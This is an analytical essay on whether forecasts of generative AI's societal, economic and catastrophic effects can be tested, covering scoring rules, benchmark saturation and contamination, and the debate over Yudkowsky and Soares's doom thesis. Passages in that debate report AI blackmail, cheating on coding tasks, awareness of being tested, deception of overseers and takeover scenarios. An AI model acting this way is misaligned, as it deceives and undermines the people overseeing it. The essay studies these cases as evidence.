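# Forecasting the Societal Effects of Generative AI: Untestable Predictions and Public Decisions under Deep Uncertainty

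## What is being forecast, and what makes uncertainty deep

Generative AI refers to AI systems that produce text, code, images or actions, including the agents built on them. Governments have to decide what to spend in response to it and what to require of the companies that build and sell it. They base these decisions on forecasts of how many jobs will be lost, how much fraud will grow, and whether the technology could one day kill a large share of humanity. Many of the forecasts with the most at stake concern events that would happen long after a parliament has to approve the spending or pass the law.

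The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": the abilities of AI models change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench rules that achieve nothing or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may get it after the damage. The dilemma is worse for risks that depend on future capabilities. The evidence on those risks is mostly modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument, whereas researchers now have robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

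The assessments also go out of date quickly. According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the first edition of the safety report came out in January 2025 and needed two supplementary updates before the year was over because capabilities were advancing too fast for its annual cycle. We can also know that a danger exists without knowing its size. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, give the example of cyberattacks. We may know that advanced systems can help with certain cyber tasks and still be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across an economy. A ministry needs that estimate to set a security budget.

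Anyone holding such a budget therefore has to ask whether anybody can test the forecasts before the decision is due, how much the government should spend if nobody can, and whether it is worth paying to monitor AI's near-term effects in the hope of deciding better later.

### Three levels of forecast

People disagree about AI forecasts partly because they are predicting different things. Sarma and colleagues, who wrote for the policy research organisation RAND and used language models for most of the drafting, distinguish three stages. First, a system with some capability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Then people build it into widely used products and workflows. Later, it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both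 be right.

A 2026 forecast of AI capability shows how checkable the first stage can be. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours, against a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

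METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to human completion time on over a hundred software tasks, then finding the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. The tasks are tidier than most paid work, so a horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI can do a professional's full day of work. The method is also nearing the limit of what it can measure. On the same 8 May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were reporting that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

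The second stage is adoption. Between May and July 2026, researchers asked senior executives in seven countries about their firms' use of AI over the next three years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that firms in most of those countries, led by American, British and German firms, expected to use less generative AI and more of every other kind. On net, 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some. These forecasts can be checked by 2029, though perhaps not cleanly, because surveys already disagree about current use. Two find that the share of American workers using generative AI is still rising towards half, and another finds that it is falling.

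The third stage is what society becomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 69 leading economists, which closed at the end of February 2026, about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. The median economist expected growth of about 2.5% a year to 2050, or 3.5% if AI progress by 2030 was rapid. In the rapid case, the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. The economists were far from sure of these forecasts, and their 80% ranges for annual growth in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%.

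*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) covers published forecasts at this third level that range from marginal effects on world GDP to "explosive" growth. It attributes the spread largely to AI researchers anticipating artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, human-level ability across most kinds of work), when most economists do not. The survey of economists suggests that this explains only part of the spread. The economists put 61% on moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, almost the same as the AI experts in that study (62%), and still forecast an economy close to its historical trend. Even when told to assume rapid progress, the median economist forecast only 3.5% growth. So a good part of the disagreement seems to be about how much AI capabilities will affect the economy.

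Historical precedents leave that step uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, but that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. How much warning a government gets depends on which precedent applies. They advise tying security measures to capabilities, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have it, and tying labour and education policy to economic data, because there is more time to adjust in those areas.

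### What would count against a forecast

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". The philosopher Karl Popper set out the idea of falsifiability in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, in English 1959) as a way to distinguish empirical science from everything else. He started from an asymmetry in logic. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes the claim. In Popper's sense, a theory is falsifiable if one can describe in advance an observable event, at a definite place and time, that would contradict it.

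A claim that something exists, with no limit of place or time, cannot be disproved, because nobody can search the whole universe for it. "AI will eventually put most people out of work" has the same form, because if it has not happened by 2040, it could still happen later. Adding a date and a quantity makes such a claim testable. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel expected AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030, and a measured share of 3% in that year would clearly count against the forecast.

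Most careful forecasters, however, state probabilities, and Popper saw that these raise a harder problem. A probability strictly between 0 and 1 rules out no single outcome. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, they can correctly reply that one such event in ten does happen. Even a long series of results never strictly contradicts a probability, since a fair coin could land heads a thousand times in a row. Popper therefore proposed a methodological rule that scientists should treat a sufficiently improbable series of results as a refutation. This rule works for coins and particle physics, but it requires a series, and advanced AI will arrive only once.

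What, then, does a forecaster mean by "25%" when there is no series? On the account that Frank Ramsey gave in the 1920s, the number expresses a degree of belief, and bets reveal it. A person who believes something to degree 25% regards 25 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it comes true. One event cannot show such a number to be true or false, but it can earn the forecaster a grade. A formula that assigns the grade is a scoring rule. The most familiar is the one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, which for a yes-or-no event comes down to

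(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Low scores are good.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that by 2028 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. If one of them does, the forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. If none does, it is (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Squaring the error also rewards honest forecasts, because someone who believes the probability is q but states p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

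Scoring a forecast also requires a resolution, which is a ruling on what happened, by criteria fixed beforehand. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the question concerned restrictions on release, and these models were already out.

### Forecasts that never get a score

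Many forecasts about AI and society are never shown to be right or wrong, or at least not in a way that helps the person who has to decide. This happens for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

Some forecasts are untestable in principle. A forecast that something will happen "eventually" can never be proved wrong. Forecasts that depend on a condition can also be untestable. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, meaning one in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A government considering whether to slow AI down would most like to know about this fivefold gap, but no observation can check it directly, because at most one of the two conditions will occur.

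Others are untestable *in time*. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. This forecast has a date and a threshold, so it can eventually be tested. But if no such event is going to happen, a government that must set its budget in 2027 will almost certainly not know that by then. For practical purposes, a forecast is unfalsifiable when no observation available before the decision could count clearly against it. Testability therefore depends partly on when the decision is made. The panel also gave one-in-four odds that such an event, if it comes at all, will come by 2031. Those odds are no use as a test in 2027 but will be of some use in 2032.

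Forecasts of human extinction pose a special problem because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. Any score will be computed in a world where extinction has not occurred, so a forecaster who gives it a probability of zero will always have a perfect score. Asking about the death of a tenth of humanity avoids this particular problem, since survivors could determine whether it had happened.

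### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used *risk* only for chances that can be measured. A fire insurer doesn't know which houses will burn next year, but knows from long records roughly how many will, and can set a premium. Knight used *uncertainty* for cases too unlike any others for such a calculation. The forecaster can still make a judgement, but has no class of similar cases from which to take a frequency. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé also apply the term to cases where the *severity* of the harm is hard to estimate, which seems sensible for AI.

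In a 2003 RAND study, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes defined deep uncertainty as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes.

AI policy faces all of these problems. Economists disagree about the right model, with some expecting decades of slow diffusion and others expecting AI to accelerate the production of ideas. Probability estimates differ too. The median expert gives a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, compared with 70% among superforecasters (people with exceptional records of accuracy) and 35% among the general public. Better definitions and more data do not reliably resolve such disagreements. Sarma and colleagues observe that even coworkers with the same training and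 data often disagree widely about how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. They add that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may still choose differently because their values differ, with one giving more weight to security and the other to innovation.

People can still state probabilities under deep uncertainty. Ramsey's bettor can always name a price for a bet, and the panel's experts give their probabilities every month. But one official's 1% and another's 10% can each be coherent, and there may be no event before the decision is due that counts against either estimate. If they budget by multiplying the probability by the same loss, the second official's expected loss will be ten times the first's. They can argue about which estimate deserves more trust, or they can use robust decision making to look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever of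 them is right.

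## Why events settle so few forecasts about AI and society

A forecast can make a clear-sounding claim with a specific date, and people can still disagree about whether it came true. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. That deadline passed in 2021. The magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, primarily in radiology, has 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, and that Hinton has since taken back the prediction.

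Hinton's forecast failed as career advice, but the part with a date on it concerned what the software could do, and it is less clear whether that part failed. Narayanan uses the case to argue that AI automates tasks rather than jobs in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on a book project with his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. But he also concedes that the growth of radiology does not seem to come from any identified capability at which radiologists beat AI. So Hinton may have been roughly right about the software, though too early, and badly wrong about the profession. Nobody can say exactly how right he was about the software, because he didn't specify which scans, which radiologists or what counts as "better".

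### One phrase, several events

Loose wording also affects forecasts that researchers collect much more carefully. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". They also asked when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which it called "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues give the median answers as 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second, a gap of 69 years.

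The need for economic deployment as well as capability doesn't fully explain the gap between the median forecasts for automating tasks and occupations, because respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two events should come close together, but respondents seem to picture something different when they read "occupation". Since the previous year's survey, the median had moved by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations, and framing the question differently under the same definition can shift estimates by another 10 to 15 years. A minister who hears that "experts have brought forward their date for human-level AI" can't tell which of these changes the speaker means.

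Forecasting platforms try to remove the vagueness with long resolution criteria, but the question then becomes narrower than its title. On the platform Metaculus, a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" requires a machine to outscore at least two of three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science on a two-hour exam. A labour ministry could learn little from that result about whether the machine could do a graduate's job.

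Some AI researchers doubt that there is a single threshold to forecast, because AI systems are expert at some things and poor at others. Sarma and colleagues think this goes too far, since "better than people at everything" is still a coherent target. But they accept that this unevenness makes progress hard to judge. A system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to the target or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

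### Tests that wear out

Even if both sides agree on what a forecast's words mean, they still need a way to measure the outcome. For AI capability, this has usually been a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts around 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and the leading models then reached the high 80s, with scores too close together to show much difference between them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate like this within two years of release. A benchmark chosen today to settle a forecast about 2035 may therefore no longer be useful by then.

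Scores can also rise because the questions have leaked into the training data. In one check on MMLU, researchers hid a wrong answer option and asked GPT-4 to fill it in, and it guessed correctly 57% of the time. Knowing the subject would not normally help anyone reproduce a wrong answer, so this suggests that the model had seen the test.

Companies also have an interest in the results. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned of this arrangement only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. If a forecast resolves on a developer's own number, somebody independent therefore needs to check that number, though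 neither episode shows that progress was unreal.

Even an accurate test score may measure the wrong thing. AI systems can pass the bar exam, but, as Narayanan remarks, lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

### Models without a track record

Forecasters sometimes answer that they rely on models of the underlying process, not on test scores. The best-known models estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, often by comparison with the human brain, and then estimate when developers could afford it. Sarma and colleagues find that the key estimates span orders of magnitude. People who disagree about how much of the brain's activity matters for intelligence will therefore get different dates, and the model may not change their views at all. A single team or individual typically builds each influential model, and independent researchers have not systematically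 tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or vary the assumptions. Weather forecasting, by contrast, has had competing research groups and decades of corrections.

No one can check who has correctly predicted when AGI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived. Forecasters who do well on short-term, well-specified questions may not do well on vague, long-term ones. AI researchers know the technology but not necessarily how to forecast, while superforecasters know how to forecast but not necessarily the technology, and there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

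Sarma and colleagues therefore rate the available signals by how robust they are. They give high ratings to trends in computing power and capital investment, and to the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. Forecasts of particular arrival dates, GDP and employment get low ratings. This is inconvenient for governments, because an employment forecast is much more useful to a finance ministry than data on computing power.

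### Compared with what?

Forecasts of societal effects are claims about causes, so checking them requires working out what would have happened without AI. The 55% increase in the Mayo Clinic's radiologists doesn't show whether AI reduces demand for them. Without AI, the clinic might have needed 80% more, or only 30% more if AI's faster readings have led doctors to order more scans.

In a small setting, an experiment can supply the comparison. METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers using AI tools from early 2025. They were 19% slower with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Tools have improved so much since then that the 19% is mainly of historical interest, but the trial is still a warning against relying on self-reports, which would have got even the direction of the effect wrong. A trial at Boston Consulting Group found that consultants with GPT-4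 did more and better work on tasks within the model's capabilities and substantially worse work on tasks outside them, so even a randomised result may not carry over to other tasks.

Nobody can randomly assign AI use across a whole economy. Researchers can compare occupations or firms that use AI heavily with others that don't, but the heavy users were probably different to begin with. The same difficulty affects forecasts of harm, such as the expert panel's forecast of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050. If criminals use a chatbot to write part of the code that shuts down a hospital network, and patients die, whoever judges the forecast has to decide whether the criminals would have managed without the chatbot.

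A government also wants to know what its own policy would change. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which would estimate how the probability changes under different policies. These would be more useful than plain forecasts, but they have the same testing problem as the panel's estimates of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress.

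### Warnings that people heed

Forecasts can also change what they describe, an effect known as reflexivity. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling became a target for the semiconductor industry, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of imminent AGI may work similarly by attracting money and talent. If medical students had taken Hinton's advice, hospitals would have had fewer radiologists and more reason to rely on software, which would have made his forecast more accurate.

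When a disaster that people warned about doesn't happen, it is usually hard to tell whether it was averted or the danger was always small. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of a book on extinction from AI, Quirk writes that the people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything were right about the dangers but wrong about "humanity's ability to decide not to die". That may be so, but the decades without nuclear war also fit the view that the danger was small.

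When a safety law passes and no catastrophe follows, observers learn little about whether the law was needed. In a hypothetical case, an alarmed forecaster gives a catastrophe a 20% chance if parliament does nothing and 2% if it passes the law, while a sceptic says 0.1% either way. Parliament passes the law and no catastrophe follows. The alarmed forecaster had given that outcome a 98% chance and the sceptic 99.9%, so an observer who initially trusted them equally should now favour the sceptic by only about 50.5 to 49.5. The sceptic will say the law wasted money and the alarmed forecaster will say it worked, and the observer can't tell from the outcome who is right. If parliament had not passed the law, the absence of a catastrophe would have been stronger evidence for the sceptic, but would still have moved the observer only to about 56 to 44.

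When countries adopt the same law at different times, the gap can help test forecasts about harms that happen often. If one country requires banks to screen for AI voice fraud two years before its neighbour does, comparing their losses gives some evidence of the rule's effect. This kind of comparison isn't possible for a single worldwide catastrophe, because it would affect every country.

### Productivity and the J-curve

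Sometimes a forecast remains unsettled even when its terms are clear and the data are good, because rival theories predict the same data. For example, when Sarma and colleagues reviewed the evidence on AI and productivity in early 2026, gains on particular tasks had not shown up in aggregate statistics. A Danish study that followed workers through early 2024 found minimal effects. These results are consistent with the view that AI will spread slowly because regulation, liability and the difficulty of reorganising a company hold it back, perhaps for decades.

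The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have a theory that fits the same numbers but predicts a very different future. They argue that a general-purpose technology needs a long period of complementary investment before its effects appear. In a hypothetical firm, 100 people produce 100 units a week. The firm takes ten of them off their normal work to redesign procedures, clean up data and train colleagues to use AI. Output falls to 90 while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten are producing something valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count better procedures as output. Once the ten return to their normal work, the reorganised firm makes 120 units a week, and measured productivity rises to 20% above where it began. Plotted over time, measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve.

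A year of flat productivity could mean that few firms have changed anything, or that many are in the temporary dip that can follow adoption. It is also compatible with the more radical view that today's figures are no guide to later systems that can solve their own deployment problems.

Narayanan puts generative AI's share of American work hours at 0.5% to 3.5% and the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which assumes that people produce a quarter more in an hour with AI. At that rate, if the share reached 18% by 2030, as the median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel expects, productivity would rise by about 4.5%, or a little under one percentage point a year over five years. The surveyed economists' central growth forecast also differs by one point from their forecast for rapid AI progress. Productivity growth often changes by a whole point from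 one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI, so it would take several years of data to distinguish between these scenarios.

Executives' plans to use less generative AI and more of the other kinds don't show which view is right either. Firms may be disappointed with the technology, which would fit the slow-diffusion view, or they may be replacing casual use of chatbots with systems built into the business, as would be expected early in a J-curve.

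A better test is to examine the investment itself. If the J-curve is right, firms should now be spending heavily on retraining and reorganisation, and the heaviest spenders should pull ahead of similar firms after a few years. If firms are buying licences and changing little else, there is no hidden investment to pay off later.

### The charge against the case for doom

The most heated argument about testability concerns human extinction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that training methods like today's give AI systems preferences that nobody chose or can predict. They conclude that once these systems are much more powerful than people, the systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

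Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "functionally unfalsifiable". The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer, but their argument doesn't depend on that. They ask only for testable predictions about the systems that come before an unfriendly superintelligence, and they find none. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this evidence because developers train models to sound friendly whatever is going on inside them. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares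 foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with both.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in a passage that Quirk quotes from the book, by distinguishing "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". We can be confident that a given lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will come up, and we know that an ice cube in hot water will melt even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go. They consider extinction by superintelligence an easy call, although its date and method are hard ones.

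This does refute the idea that a forecaster who can't predict the path can't predict the end. An atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but its chance of lasting an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. These predictions are easy, though, because physicists have measured the half-life on enormous numbers of identical atoms and people have watched a great many ice cubes melt, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. A theory good enough to make the end nearly certain also usually implies something about the middle. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth in 2040 can say where it will be in 2030, and colleagues can check. So it seems fair to ask Yudkowsky and Soares for some predictions about the years before superintelligence, even if not for all of them.

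The demand for evidence can also go wrong. In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky imagines a spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme who tells doubters to ignore abstract theory because, empirically, every investor has received back 144% after two years. The payments are real, but expecting them to continue also requires a theory, namely that whatever produced them will continue. People who infer from today's well-behaved chatbots that superintelligence will behave well are making the same kind of assumption and need to justify it. A sceptical investor doesn't have to rely on theory alone, because an auditor can inspect the books before the scheme collapses. The equivalent for AI would be a reliable way to inspect a model's goals.

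S.K. defends the book line by line in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, and argues that no current model could survive without people or take over, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying now. Models are also likely to know when someone is testing them. On this view, the absence of plots doesn't favor either theory, because both predict it.

I think this is right about plots, or mostly right, but it creates a difficulty elsewhere.

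The book's online appendix lists cases of misbehaviour, such as blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and presents them as just what the theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices, not alien ones, while S.K. counters that GPT-4o's obsession with spirals is hardly human. Whoever is right, probability theory implies that seeing misbehaviour should raise our confidence in a theory only if not seeing it would have lowered that confidence.

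Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance of being true, and thinks such misbehaviour is 90% likely if the theory is true and 60% likely if it is false. Seeing the misbehaviour raises their estimate to 60%, and not seeing it would have lowered it to 20%. Defenders of the book can treat current models as evidence or as uninformative, but they can't count bad behaviour in the theory's favour and ignore good behaviour.

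How testable a theory is also depends on which rival it is compared with. Yudkowsky's side made predictions that could have failed when it disagreed with people who thought human-level AI was impossible this century, and rapid progress has favoured it. But its theory and that of people who expect equally powerful AI to turn out safe imply few differences before the final outcome. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage in which AI can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world, and people find and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the fixes must then work on the first try against a system that could take over. A decade of successful fixes would fit both accounts, though it would fit the optimistic one somewhat better.

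According to a Lawfare review of the book, the risk depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Only the third is sure to produce observations in time for governments to use them.

### The same charge against "normal technology"

Critics make a similar complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor, who are often cast as the sober alternative. As a forecast, "AI as normal technology" holds that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. A review in Jotwell summarises the three steps in that process: invention of a method, innovation that turns it into a useful tool, and diffusion through society. Narayanan sees limits on the speed of every step. Products are less reliable than demonstrations, people and organisations take time to change, and AI systems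 that have already learned what they can from the internet must now learn from use, so slow adoption also slows invention.

The prediction that AI will be a "normal" technology is hard to test because the word can describe so many outcomes. Narayanan expects generative AI to mediate most knowledge work, as the internet does now, and foresees a "near-total redefinition of work" on the scale of the industrial revolution. The slides summarise the outlook for labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." It is hard to think of an employment figure that would contradict that sentence. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan describes AI systems to which chief executives could hand most or all of the big decisions in running a company. The essay objects that such systems would be AGI or close to it, and that calling them normal stretches the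 term a long way.

Still, the theory is easier to test than the case for doom. Narayanan names a type of evidence for each stage: benchmarks for methods, controlled studies of how much products help users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the deeper changes. The speed limit on invention can already be checked, and the rapid improvement that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 counts somewhat against it. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. A tournament can settle that prediction within a year or two.

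### Observations that would count against each theory

Fixing dates and thresholds now can make each of these theories more testable. The tests below follow from the mechanism each theory describes. The thresholds are illustrative, and the theories' proponents might well want different ones.

| Theory | Observation that would count against it | By the end of |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces alien goals, and superintelligence will kill everyone | Auditors reliably find goals that others have secretly planted in models, and the same methods find no unintended long-term goals in three successive generations of leading models | 2029 |
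| Developers can make AI safe by finding and fixing problems as they arise | Deception of overseers returns in each new generation after developers thought they had fixed it, and grows more frequent as models become more capable | 2029 |
| AI is a normal technology whose effects take decades | AI clearly beats the best human teams at forecasting political events | 2028 |
| AI is a normal technology whose effects take decades | AI assists in over 30% of American work hours, and productivity growth has averaged more than 4% a year for three years | 2031 |
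| Productivity is in the early part of a J-curve | Firms that spent most on retraining and reorganisation are no more productive than similar firms that only bought the software | 2032 |
| Highly capable AI will overcome the usual barriers to adoption | AI has been able to complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own for three years, and firms with access still adopt it no faster than before | 2032 |

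None of these results would refute a theory outright. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that an audit of a weaker system reveals little about a stronger one. Anyone who accepts that should lower their probability only slightly after a clean audit, but they would have to say by how much before seeing the result. A government that sets its budget in 2027 will have none of these results, but it could have half of them if it reviews the budget in 2030.

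## How forecasts that could be checked have turned out

A government that sets its budget in 2027 can't wait for those tests, but it can look at AI forecasts whose target dates have passed. Most of these were made only one to four years ahead. Nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI's abilities, and customers' spending on them, would grow. Several of the best-known forecasts about elections, jobs and public opinion overestimated how much would change and how quickly.

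### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and asked them 172 questions. Some of the forecasts could be checked within a couple of years, and others not until 2100.

The organisers wanted the two groups to learn from each other. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes a four-stage process that rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants worked alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally could read another team's reasoning.

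The institute could not pay forecasters based on whether humanity went extinct by 2100, so for such questions it rewarded them for predicting what the other participants would say. This works if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, because the truth is then the best guess about everyone else's answer. It works less well if people can guess the usual answer without thinking about the question.

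The median AI expert's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

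*The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, notes that the participants were supposed to converge on good predictions but didn't. The institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

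### What had come due by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the scores. Four of the resolved questions concerned AI. Three were about benchmark scores, and the fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which AI achieved in July 2025.

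| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four of these events would happen if the events were independent, which they weren't. Language models improved faster than people expected, and that alone could push up all four results, so it is fairer to count this as one large mistake than as four. Both groups made this mistake, but the superforecasters made it more severely.

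Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. The AI experts may have known something that the superforecasters didn't. But experts may also simply tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on, and AI happened to progress faster than forecast.

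Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, the typical participant didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

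The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-term dangers. The correlations were all close to zero, so the short-run scores gave no basis for choosing between the 3% and 0.38% estimates. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

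### Forecasts for a single year

People who follow AI closely have done better over shorter periods. Around the turn of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people answered. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of this turning out extremely badly above 10%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

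| Measure | Start of survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
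| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast is slightly less impressive than it looks, because many respondents weren't starting from a top score of 2%. OpenAI's o3 model had raised it to 24% by the time the organisers updated the survey's reference figures. The benchmark forecasts were still good overall, though the Cybench forecast was much too low. Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

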